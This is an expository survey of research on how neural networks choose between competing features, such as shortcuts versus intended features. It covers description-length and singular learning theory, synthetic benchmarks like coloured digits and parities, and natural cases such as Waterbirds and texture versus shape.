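The intended feature in this example still pays 0.05 excess bits per example, so something else in the input must predict the label better. Suppose a more complicated solution uses that extra information and makes no avoidable errors, but takes 20,000 bits to describe. The total costs are then:

| Training examples | Shortcut | Intended feature | Complicated solution |
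|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 2,050 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,500 | 2,500 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,500 | 52,000 | 20,000 |

The intended feature gives the shortest encoding when there are between 6,000 and 360,000 examples. With fewer, there is too little data to justify learning it, and with more, there is enough to justify learning something more accurate that may fail elsewhere. For example, a hospital's X-rays might contain many small clues to how each ward selects its patients. Learning them all would improve accuracy at that hospital but be useless at another.

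### A test with coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested whether real networks switch features at the predicted sizes. L is hard to measure because there is no direct way to count the bits a network needs for "digit shape". They used prequential coding, which never transmits the model. The sender and receiver agree on an untrained network and a training procedure. The sender encodes the first few labels with the untrained network, both sides train on those labels, the sender encodes the next few with the trained network, and so on. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train the final network without any more information, so the message length covers both the labels and the model. Subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the final network leaves the number of bits for the model.

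For example, suppose a network needs 1 bit per label to encode the first 500 labels, 0.5 for the next 1,000 and 0.1 after that. The model's description length is the excess over that final rate, which is 500 × 0.9 + 1,000 × 0.4 = 850 bits. A feature is simple by this measure if the network needs few examples to learn it, however many training steps it takes on each dataset. Marty and colleagues measured each feature's description length on data in which they had shuffled all the other features. They also measured partly trained networks, which capture a cruder version of a feature in fewer bits. For each dataset size, they predicted that the network would learn the candidate that needed the fewest bits in total.

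The task was to classify handwritten digits as "5 or more" or "below 5". Each picture came from one of two environments. In one, red digits were labelled "5 or more" and green digits "below 5", and in the other the colours were swapped. The rightmost column of pixels could also hold a watermark, a random pattern from that environment's own set. A network that had memorized the watermarks could identify the environment and then predict the label from the colour.

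In one scenario there was no useful watermark, and 75% of the pictures came from the same environment, so colour alone gave the right label 75% of the time, while shape always did. The theory predicts that networks will use colour when data are scarce and shape when they are plentiful. In the other scenario the environments were equally common, which made colour useless by itself. Label noise limited shape to 85% accuracy. Colour and watermark together always gave the right label, but using them required memorizing 100 patterns. The theory predicts that networks will use shape at first and later stop using it.

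The researchers trained small networks on datasets of many sizes and measured their reliance on each feature by shuffling it across the test pictures and recording the drop in accuracy. In both scenarios, the networks switched features at about the predicted dataset size. When the researchers varied the noise and the number of watermarks, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 and were close to equal. The switch was more gradual than predicted because networks near the crossover used some of each feature, while the theory included only solutions that used one or the other.

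This is a real quantitative forecast because the cost estimates came from networks that had never trained on the competing features together. But the networks had only two hidden layers, the images were 32 pixels wide, and the researchers could switch each feature on and off separately, which few real datasets allow.

### Counting parameter settings

Singular learning theory reaches a similar trade-off through Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts with some weight on every setting of the network's parameters and multiplies each weight by the probability of the data under that setting. A solution's share is the total weight of the settings that implement it, so a solution can gain by fitting the data better or by occupying more of the parameter space.

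The theory measures the second advantage with the learning coefficient, λ. Near a solution, some parameter settings have a loss within a small tolerance of the solution's own. If halving the tolerance divides the volume of these settings by 2^λ, the coefficient is λ. With two parameters and a loss of a² + b², the settings form a disc whose area halves when the tolerance does, so λ = 1. If the loss is a², b makes no difference, so the volume shrinks only by a factor of √2 and λ = 1/2. The second model is simpler, although both have two parameters. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise describes simplicity in this sense as a smaller λ, which has nothing directly to do with the number of parameters.

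With n examples, a solution's cost is approximately n × loss + λ × ln n, and a lower cost means a larger share. If two solutions fit equally well, the one with the smaller λ has the lower cost. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) shows that a simple solution can have the lower cost even when a complicated one fits better, as long as n / ln n is less than the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. Suppose λ is 10 for the simple solution and 50 for the complicated one, and their losses differ by 0.01. The simple solution then has the lower cost until n / ln n reaches 4,000, at about 43,000 examples. Unlike L in the earlier formula, the complexity term grows with the dataset, because more data justify specifying the parameters more precisely. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that an AI system could therefore learn a simplified version of the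 values its training data specify, even if the data contain no mistakes.

The formula ignores smaller terms that can matter when n is modest. A bigger problem for forecasting is that researchers normally estimate λ around a solution that training has already reached. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) instead derives a formula for λ, but only for shallow networks with quadratic units.

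In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested the theory on a task where two solutions fit the training data perfectly. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to say whether a sequence of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out every badly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as ")(", so a network could get every training label right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. The omitted sequences serve as a conflict test, on which a network that only counts scores 0 and one that checks nesting scores 1. The 100 models averaged 0.31, and most of them counted.

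Wang and Murfet took models that had learned one rule or the other and measured how each training sequence affected the two solutions' learning coefficients. Sequences that were correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end made nesting more complex and left counting almost unchanged. Adding more of these sequences should therefore favour counting, and when the researchers did so, all 100 new models used counting, with an average score of 0.004. They also added sequences meant to make counting more complex. The average score rose to 0.497, as they had hoped, but the sequences had instead made both solutions simpler, nesting more than counting.

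Both rules label all the added sequences identically, so the extra data changed which rule the network learned without providing evidence for one over the other. Checking that the training labels favour the intended rule would therefore miss this effect. However, the method first needs trained examples of both solutions, and it predicts how a change in data will shift the odds between them, but not which rule the next run will learn.

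The theory also describes Bayesian learning exactly but SGD only by analogy. Some of the best evidence for the analogy comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025). In one of its tasks, a transformer sees balls drawn from an urn and must predict the next one. It can memorize the urns in its training set and identify which one the balls came from, or it can use a general method based on counting the balls drawn so far. A Bayesian model that weighed each strategy's fit against its complexity predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without access to their weights. The model has three adjustable parameters, and it also worked in conditions that the researchers had not used to set them.

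Transformers trained on more urns tended towards the general method, while those trained for longer on a moderate number of urns switched from the general method back to memorizing. Longer training had the same effect here as extra data in the table above. The networks eventually adopted a more complicated solution because it fitted the training set better. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a similar result for transformers trained on linear regression, which first approached the solution with the lower estimated λ and then settled on the one with the higher.

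### Simplicity before training

If simple functions occupy more of the parameter space, networks with random parameters should mostly compute simple functions. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Neural Redshift* by giving untrained networks random weights and recording their outputs over a grid of inputs. They measured the complexity of the resulting pattern by the frequencies of the waves needed to reproduce it, the order of the polynomials needed, and how much a standard compression program could shrink it. The three measures largely agreed.

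The results depended on the architecture, especially the activation function, which is the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. ReLU, the most common one, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Nearly all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With sine or tanh activations, the functions became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer, made functions simpler, while multiplying internal signals together made them more complex. Adding units to a layer had no effect. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model, also produced fairly repetitive text, and how repetitive the text was depended on the activation function.

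Teney and colleagues then connected this to shortcuts by training networks on digits beside a coloured band, where the label rose with both the digit and the colour's intensity. Multiplying the inputs to each activation function by a larger constant made the untrained network's function more complex. Networks with a small constant learned to use colour, those with an intermediate constant learned the digit best, and those with a very large constant learned the digit less well. The complexity of the untrained networks therefore tracked which feature they used after training, although the comparison was between different architectures on the same data. Predicting which feature a single network will use would also require measuring the complexity of colour and shape on the same scale.

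A follow-up paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), searched for activation functions that favour a chosen feature. Each training picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit and were no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function selected to favour photographs made networks rely more on the photograph, but with enough training they again relied mainly on the digit. Architecture therefore influences which feature a network learns but does not determine it. The paper lists as an open problem how to predict, before training, how well an architecture will suit a dataset.

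### Features that are worth more together

In all of these examples, the labels determine which features are useful to encode. Self-supervised models learn without labels, by predicting one part of their data from another. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, has an encoder that turns each observation into a short list of numbers and a predictor that forecasts the next observation's list. The encoder produces both the input and the target of the prediction, so there is no fixed label for measuring a feature's predictivity. A regularizer keeps the encoder from giving every observation the same list, which would make the prediction trivial.

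Earlier work judged each feature by how predictable it is, which implies that a JEPA would discard a traffic light that changes at random. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that training selects whole sets of features. They prove that, among sets that exactly fill the available capacity, training favours the one whose current values carry the most information about its own next values. The proof assumes normally distributed prediction errors and an ideally trained model.

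Suppose a model can keep only two of four yes-or-no features. The first is a traffic light that changes at random, and the second is a cyclist whose next move depends only on the light's current colour. Neither feature's current value helps predict its own next value. The other two features are unrelated to anything else and carry 0.5 and 0.3 bits about their own next values. The theory predicts that the model will keep the light and the cyclist, because the light's current colour determines the cyclist's next move, which gives the pair 1 bit about its own next state. Ranking features one by one would select the other two, which carry 0.8 bits in total.

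Levy and colleagues trained models to represent collages of small photographs with only three numbers, so that features had to compete. In one experiment, a randomly changing light influenced which of two photographs would be replaced next. The stronger its influence, the more accurately a separate classifier could read the light's colour from the three numbers, even though the light's next colour was still as random as a coin flip. In another experiment, strengthening the link between two photographs made the model represent them better and an unrelated pair worse, even though the unrelated pair had not changed.

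These experiments support the direction of the predicted effects but do not test their size. The theory also leaves some details unexplained. For example, when the researchers gave the predictor direct access to one photograph, the model represented one member of the unrelated pair better and the other worse. It is still useful for a forecaster to know that a feature's chances of being learned can depend on what else is in the data, so measuring features separately may give the wrong answer.

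### Objections

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats a complexity measure and a description language as the same thing. No language can make everything simple, since at most 2^k functions can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, but we can choose which functions get the short descriptions. A language with a single symbol for "waterbird" would give the intended feature a short description. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program can include a translator. But if two features differ by 1,500 bits and the translator takes 5,000, switching languages could still change which feature is simpler.

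The best reply is to measure description length with a code based on the network itself. Prequential coding already does this, because its result depends on the architecture and training procedure. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) constructs a code that gives shorter descriptions to functions occupying more of a network's parameter space. The paper proves that the code's overhead grows as λ × log n, so the bit-counting and Bayesian theories measure closely related quantities. It also found that language models with a larger estimated λ were harder to compress, in tests on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

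This reply makes the forecast specific to one learner. As Marty and colleagues point out, it also means that pretraining can change the forecast, because a network that already represents birds needs fewer additional bits to use them.

Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, because no program can find the shortest description of every object. Compression programs give only upper limits, and the object with the lower limit may be the more complex one. But a forecaster needs only the code lengths for a particular learner, which can be measured. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends prequential coding for fine-tuning because it avoids having to guess a network's complexity from its number of parameters. The estimates were good enough for coloured digits, but they have to be tested in other cases.

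The most practical objection is that estimating a feature's cost by training on it amounts to a pilot run that takes a lot of compute. Every point on a cost curve requires training a network from scratch, and Marty and colleagues repeated each one three to ten times. For this reason, they used only small networks and simple pictures. For a single small dataset, training the network and running a conflict test would take less compute.

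The method could save money when the same estimates serve many forecasts. Once the solution costs of colour and shape have been measured, the formula gives the crossover for each new level of colour noise, and for datasets much larger than those in the pilot runs. But the forecaster must already have identified both features and be able to produce data in which only one of them is informative.

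## Laboratory datasets with competing features built in

Researchers can rarely separate one feature from another in ordinary photographs, and *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) points out that there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Researchers avoid both problems by building their own datasets. They choose the features and how often each one predicts the correct label, train a network, and run a conflict test between those features.

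### Reading features from an untrained network

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested a predictor that doesn't require training the network. They generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They passed images through two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, with their random starting weights, and trained a linear classifier to identify each property from the networks' upper layers. The classifier was most accurate for colour, then shape, then texture, and beat chance on all three.

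Hermann and Lampinen next trained the networks on images in which two properties always went together, so that either one predicted the label. After training, colour was much easier to read than shape, and shape was much easier to read than texture, in both architectures. The less readable property in a pair was sometimes harder to read than before training, even though it predicted every label. The order of readability in the untrained networks had therefore correctly predicted the order after training. This is weak evidence, because random guessing would get both comparisons right one time in four, but the method takes very little compute. They suggest using it to predict which features a network might use.

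These image experiments measured what the networks represented, which may differ from what they used to choose an answer. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its internal activity. Because a feature can dominate a network's representation without competing with another to determine the answer, a conflict test is better evidence of reliance.

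Hermann and Lampinen ran something close to a conflict test on simpler data. Each input was a string of 32 bits. Half of the bits carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried a hard one that required combining bits nonlinearly. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the easy feature's match rate from 50% to 100%. To see which feature the network relied on, they made each one uninformative in turn and measured accuracy. The network already relied more on the easy feature when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time. The easy feature was also more readable before training, but no one could have predicted from readability alone that the switch would come before 80% rather than at 89%. Forecasting which of two unequally predictive features a network will rely on also requires knowing how large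 a gap in predictivity a given difference in ease can offset.

### Digits above trucks

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined pictures from two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Every image in one class had a 0 above a car, and every image in the other had a 1 above a truck. Four large convolutional architectures learned to use the digit alone. Shuffling the photographs among the test images had essentially no effect on the networks' outputs, while shuffling the digits made those outputs useless. Yet the photographs alone were nearly sufficient to tell the classes apart, as one of the four architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained only on cars and trucks.

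The researchers called the digits simpler by analogy with artificial data, where they could define simplicity exactly. Each artificial example was a list of 50 numbers. The sign of one number indicated the class. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so a classifier needed four cut-off points to separate them. The researchers defined a feature's complexity as the fewest linear pieces a boundary needs to classify the examples as well as that feature allows, which is one for the simple feature and four for the banded ones.

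Each of the 50 features predicted the label perfectly, but the networks used only the simple one. Shuffling the 49 banded features together left a standard ranking score at a perfect 1.00, while shuffling the simple one reduced it to 0.50, which is chance. Raising the number of banded features to 249 made no difference. The networks could learn the bands, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple feature. Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer, in which the weights on a three-band feature barely move from their starting values.

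In a further experiment, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each of the other 49 features had seven bands and was always correct. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 94% to 95% on new data. They scored 98% or more on the training data, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions, as the Waterbirds networks did. Any one of the other 49 features would have accounted for those exceptions. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and other training settings did not fix this.

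But a different training method can change the result. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) returned to the digits and trucks with several rounds of projected gradient descent. Networks from later rounds extracted substantially more information about the photographs than those from early rounds. The preference for digits therefore depends on both the data and the training method, and a forecast has to specify both.

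### More than two cues

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, put four features in competition. They used pictures of simple shapes on a black background and gave each of three classes its own colour, size, shape and orientation, so each cue alone gave the right label on every training picture. The test pictures mixed the cues in every combination, and the researchers scored each network's answers against each cue separately. A network that follows colour alone scores 100% against colour and 33.3% against each of the other three.

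They tried a fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision Transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches), with ten random starts each. All three architectures relied almost entirely on colour. The ResNet also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers stopped colour from predicting the class, scale became the dominant cue.

Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment with 33,488 photographs of faces, in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, and least on age, though no cue dominated as colour had. An age classifier trained on such data would therefore behave more like an ethnicity classifier. None of the three cues could fully account for the networks' perfect accuracy on faces that matched the training pattern, and the researchers suspect that the networks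 also used a fourth cue that nobody had labelled.

To explain the order for the simple shapes, the researchers trained ResNets of different sizes to learn one cue at a time, and recorded how many parameters each cue required for a training error below 1%. Colour took 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600, shape 17,600, and orientation more than 273,000, the largest size they tried. The networks had used the cues in the same order. A random ordering of four cues would match one time in 24, so this is somewhat better evidence than the two contests between colour, shape and texture. The researchers also measured how far they could move a trained network's parameters before retraining made it use a different cue. Ranking the cues by that distance put shape ahead of scale, which doesn't match the order in which the networks used them. The measure also can't be used for forecasting, because it requires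 networks that have already learned each cue.

### Predictivity against availability

Hermann and colleagues created artificial data in which predictivity and availability can be varied separately. Each example starts with two numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the intended feature. Given a label y of 1 or −1, both numbers are drawn from normal distributions with mean yμ and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.6 between them. The sign of each number serves as a prediction of the label. Predictivity depends only on μ, and the sign matches the label 90% of the time when μ is 1.28 and 85% of the time when μ is 1.04.

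The researchers then convert the two numbers into an input of 100 numbers in a way that sets how easy each is to find:

1. Amplification multiplies the feature by a factor α and lays it along its own random direction in the 100-dimensional space.
2. Nesting passes the result through a chosen number of random tanh layers, which preserve the feature but make it harder to recover.

The network's input is the sum of the two embedded features. Neither step changes how often a feature is right.

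To measure reliance, they ask the trained network to classify 900 combinations of the two features on an even grid. Let a_s be the share of answers that match the shortcut's sign and a_c the share that match the intended feature's sign. Their measure is equivalent to

reliance = |2a_s − 1| − |2a_c − 1|

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best possible classifier

Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the intended feature. Suppose the shortcut is right 85% of the time and the intended feature 90%. The best classifier then gives the intended feature about two and a half times the shortcut's weight, and its reliance is about −0.67. A network that used both features equally would have a reliance of 0 and therefore a shortcut bias of 0.67, the difference between its reliance and the best classifier's.

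When each feature was right 90% of the time, eight-layer networks relied more on whichever the researchers had amplified, and enough amplification could outweigh lower predictivity. When the shortcut had 85% predictivity and 64 times the amplification, bias toward it grew as the researchers added layers, and was larger in networks with ReLU or tanh activations than in otherwise similar linear ones. When amplification was equal, the networks relied more on the less nested feature.

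A theorem supports part of this. It applies to very wide two-layer networks, described by their kernel, and measures how much the learned function changes when one feature is rescaled. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of α × μ. If the intended feature is right 90% of the time, the ReLU network should therefore be more sensitive to a shortcut that is right 85% of the time once the shortcut's amplification is about 1.24 times the intended feature's. A shortcut that is right 60% of the time needs a factor of about 5. These factors should not be taken literally, because the proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that each class forms a tight cluster. The two features' effects also differ only from the ninth derivative onwards, so the theorem gives the direction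 of the bias but little information about its size.

The result for linear networks is consistent with the earlier linear example, in which a shortcut of twice the scale supplied 80% of the output. The two features in that example always agreed. In Hermann and colleagues' data the features often disagree, so only one linear rule minimizes the squared error, and a linear network can cancel the amplification by giving the amplified feature a smaller weight.

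The researchers applied the same design to images. Each picture contained a circle, whose colour gave the value of the shortcut, and a square, whose colour gave the value of the intended feature. When both were equally predictive, a ResNet-18's bias towards the circle grew as the circle covered more pixels. With the size factor at 4, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle was less predictive than the square. This could help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

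They then tested that explanation on a version of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the correct label 99% of the time. Networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, removed patches of the background, or blurred or added noise to the background. Removing the background's colour also raised accuracy on pictures where the bird and background conflicted. The researchers trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change. The direction of these effects is well established and could guide anyone building a dataset, but the experiments do not give a formula for how large a bird must be before a network will use it.

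### Parities and architectures

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) sets availability differently, through the length of a parity feature. A parity feature is a string of bits in which about half of the positions matter, and its value depends on whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. A network that has found all but one of the positions still does no better than guessing, so it cannot approach the answer gradually. Longer strings are harder because they allow more possible sets of positions, 70 for 8 bits and 12,870 for 16. The paper sets the feature's predictivity with random errors.

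Paren trained over 50,000 networks, each either a small Transformer or a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain fully connected network. With 8,000 examples of a single parity that was always right, both reliably learned it on strings of up to 16 bits. With ten times as much data, the MLP reached 22 bits, but the Transformer got worse. At 18 bits it was only 51% accurate on its training data after the fixed 10,000 steps. When Paren increased the steps in proportion to the data, the Transformer reached 20 bits with 240,000 examples, so the extra data had slowed its learning but not made the parity unlearnable.

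The two architectures also traded predictivity against availability at different rates. Transformers handled features that were often wrong better than MLPs did, but handled long strings worse. Part of the difference may come from the settings, since the Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, a lower learning rate and more regularization. Whatever the cause, a forecaster can't assume that a trade-off measured on one model will hold for another.

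One experiment combined a strong parity feature that was always right with five weak ones that were each right 60% of the time. A majority vote of the weak features would be right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they struggled to use the strong feature once it had 10 bits or more. When the weak features had only 2 bits each, the networks failed only once the strong feature had 14 bits or more. Easier weak features thus interfered less, the opposite of what a simple ranking by availability would suggest. With only two competing features, both architectures always used the better one when they had at least 80,000 examples. This fits the theory that enough data eventually justifies a more complicated solution.

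In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) went further and designed a failure in advance. They trained Transformers on bit strings containing random errors and tested them on clean strings. The Transformers recovered some parity and majority rules that LSTMs, an older type of sequence model, could not, but they usually failed on random rules involving a few bits. The researchers explain these failures by sensitivity, which is how readily a rule's answer changes when one input bit changes. When the inputs contain errors, the best predictor is typically less sensitive than the true rule, so a bias towards simple functions leads the network away from the true rule. The researchers then used this bias to make Transformers learn a wrong solution. Anyone can calculate a rule's sensitivity without training a network, so this comes closer to a forecast than explaining a failure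 afterwards does.

### When a cue is reliable

In all these experiments, a feature's predictivity stays fixed during training. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tests whether a cue's reliability early in training matters. Park, Lee and colleagues gave each of ten classes its own texture and varied how often the texture matched the object.

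One set of experiments kept existing image networks fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. The next table gives results on conflicting pictures, where the object and texture belong to different classes.

| How often texture matches the object in training | Digits: accuracy on the object | CIFAR-10: accuracy on the object | CIFAR-10: answers that follow the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 59% | 57% | 5% |
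| 75% | 38% | 45% | 29% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 11% | 86% |

Degrading the training images did not work as a substitute for making the texture less predictive. When the images were degraded but the texture remained fully predictive, accuracy on the object in CIFAR-10 was only 6%.

These results concern reliability in general, because the classifier saw the same match rate throughout training. To test early reliability, the researchers trained whole networks on CIFAR-10 in two stages. After a first stage at a 10% match rate, the networks followed the texture on 7% of conflicting pictures, compared with 75% after a first stage at a 75% match rate. Training then continued on data where the texture was highly predictive. After a single epoch, or pass through the data, the first group followed the texture 83% of the time. After 48 epochs, every network followed it every time. Starting with a low match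 rate delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it, so a forecast based on the first stage alone would have been wrong.

The two sets of experiments also show how much the starting network matters. At the same 75% match rate, the classifiers on fixed networks followed the texture 29% of the time, while the networks trained from scratch followed it 75% of the time. Most of the fixed networks had already been trained on other images, which presumably made the objects easier to recognize.

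Early training can mislead a forecaster in another way. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) extracted 10,000 features from an image classifier and compared each one's complexity with its contribution to the classifier's decisions. After one epoch, the important features were no simpler than the rest. The preference for simple features appeared only later, so a pilot run that stopped after one epoch would have missed it.

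### Which rankings carry over

Networks relied on colour more than shape in both Hermann and Lampinen's images and Scimeca and colleagues', across five architectures. The results for texture are less consistent. Networks relied on shape more than texture in Hermann and Lampinen's images, but networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are known to classify objects more by texture than by shape. Hermann and Lampinen's textures were small patterns filling a plain outline, whereas the texture of a photographed cat is its fur. These kinds of texture differ greatly in availability, so a ranking of texture and shape from one dataset is a poor guide to another. Pretraining can also change the ranking. For example, a network that had already seen dogs and cats relied on the animal more than on its colour.

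In new settings, it is therefore safer to rely on a method of measuring availability than on a list of the features that networks preferred in these experiments. The method has to measure availability independently of which feature the network learns, and some of these studies do not meet this requirement.

### The circularity objection

Hermann and colleagues introduce availability as the factors that make a network more likely to use a feature than its statistics alone would predict. If this is the definition, availability is circular and predicts nothing. In most of their experiments, the researchers avoid this problem by setting a feature's amplification, nesting or size before training, so they could have found that it had no effect. But when they trained networks on Waterbirds and celebrity photographs before making any such changes, the networks relied more on the background, or on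 whether a person was smiling, than predictivity could explain. The researchers "conclude that the non-core feature is more available", but this only gives the excess reliance a name. For Waterbirds, their later changes to the bird's size and the background supply the independent evidence.

Paren notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition of availability, but they can measure several of the candidates without watching the two features compete:

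| Measure | How to obtain it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification, nesting or size in pixels (Hermann and colleagues) | Set it while building the data | Requires control over the data |
| Readability from the untrained network (Hermann and Lampinen) | Train a linear classifier on the network's activity | Gives an order but no exchange rate with predictivity |
| Number of linear pieces (Shah and colleagues) | Work it out from the feature's definition | Nobody can count the pieces for a truck |
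| Parameters needed to learn the cue alone (Scimeca and colleagues) | Train networks of many sizes on one cue | Takes many training runs |
| Description length (Marty and colleagues) | Train on data with the other features shuffled | Takes many training runs |
| Alignment with the kernel (*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*) | Calculate it from the untrained network's gradients | Can reflect a third feature instead |
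| Share of the data's variance (Li and colleagues) | Calculate it from the raw data | Misses features that depend on combinations of inputs |

The last measure takes the least computation. Li and colleagues used it, without a network, to find that colour accounted for 25.43% of the variance in a set of coloured digits. But the measure compares the average input for each value of a feature, and those averages are identical for any parity of two or more random bits. It would therefore give every such parity a share of zero and could not distinguish an 8-bit parity, which is fairly easy to learn, from a 22-bit one. Paren expects the measures to agree closely in practice, since all of them reflect how much information it takes to describe a feature. They may agree on natural images, but these experiments do not test that.

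A measure avoids circularity only if its predictions can be wrong. Alignment with the kernel gave the wrong answer for the shrunken birds in Waterbirds, which counts against its accuracy but also shows that it was making a real prediction.

With seven measures to choose from, someone who already knows which feature won can nearly always find a measure that explains it. Even if all seven were coin flips, at least one would agree with the winner of any given contest 127 times out of 128. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the measure first and then testing it on new pairs of features, much as Marty and colleagues did with description length. Readability from the untrained network is the obvious measure to test next, since it takes minutes to compute and has so far been tested on only a handful of contests.

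## Natural benchmarks and repeated runs: what is seen only after training

Researchers who build their own datasets know which features compete in them. In ordinary photographs and text, researchers have to discover those features, and they have nearly always done so after a trained network failed. Even when the features are known, two training runs on the same data can produce different solutions, which limits how accurately anyone can predict the result of a single run.

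### Backgrounds

The Waterbirds dataset reproduces a known failure. Sagawa and colleagues did choose the background as the shortcut before training anything, but researchers already knew by then that image classifiers could depend on backgrounds. In 2020, Kai Xiao and others tested trained ImageNet classifiers for this dependence by giving them pictures in which the object and the background came from different photographs. They were checking existing networks for a suspected problem, not predicting what a new one would learn. Three years later, Hermann and colleagues found that larger features are more available, which may explain the reliance on backgrounds.

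### Texture or shape

The common expectation that convolutional networks (CNNs) recognize objects by shape rather than texture was wrong. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, recount that early accounts described CNNs as combining simple edges into complex shapes. In 2019, a team led by Robert Geirhos tested this using images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. They made these images with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. CNNs trained on ImageNet tended to name the object the texture came from, in this case the chair, while people tended to name the object whose shape they saw, the boat.

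Burgert and colleagues dispute the conclusion that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture. The repainted pictures carried over colours and bits of outline along with the texture, so they did not isolate texture as a cue. The texture also filled the background, so it covered more of the picture than the shape did. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's silhouette, which may have biased them towards shape.

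Their alternative is to weaken one feature at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They used 800 ImageNet pictures from 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, then used a 6-by-6 grid to also break up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

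| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (another CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The second column is the strongest evidence against a pure texture bias. Shuffling small pieces leaves the texture inside them intact, so a network that needed only texture should have stayed accurate, but the basic ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy. The comparison between columns is weaker evidence. Burgert and colleagues found that a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used here left about half of the texture in place, while the finer shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced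 accuracy more. They also acknowledge that shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces.

The two tests can also give different results for the same network, and both can be correct. Suppose a network adds up two cues, each coded as +1 or −1, and gives texture twice the weight of shape. When the cues conflict, it always follows texture. But removing texture doesn't lower its accuracy, because shape alone still gives the right answer. A forecast that "the network will use texture" would pass the conflict test and fail the removal test, so a forecaster has to name the test in advance.

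The ranking also changes with the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. The medical models depended more on colour, and the aerial and satellite models on texture. Neither "CNNs prefer texture" nor "CNNs prefer local shape" holds in both fields.

### Frequency shortcuts

Any picture can be written as a sum of waves, with low frequencies for gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies for fine detail. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these waves that a network relies on to recognize a class. People can't easily see such a shortcut in a photograph, so they are unlikely to suspect it.

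In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues trained networks on artificial images with four classes, one of which used only a single band of frequencies. The networks learned that class first whichever band it used, even the highest. Their order of learning depended on which frequencies set a class apart from the others. Networks learn low frequencies first when fitting continuous quantities, but a forecast based on that rule would have been wrong here.

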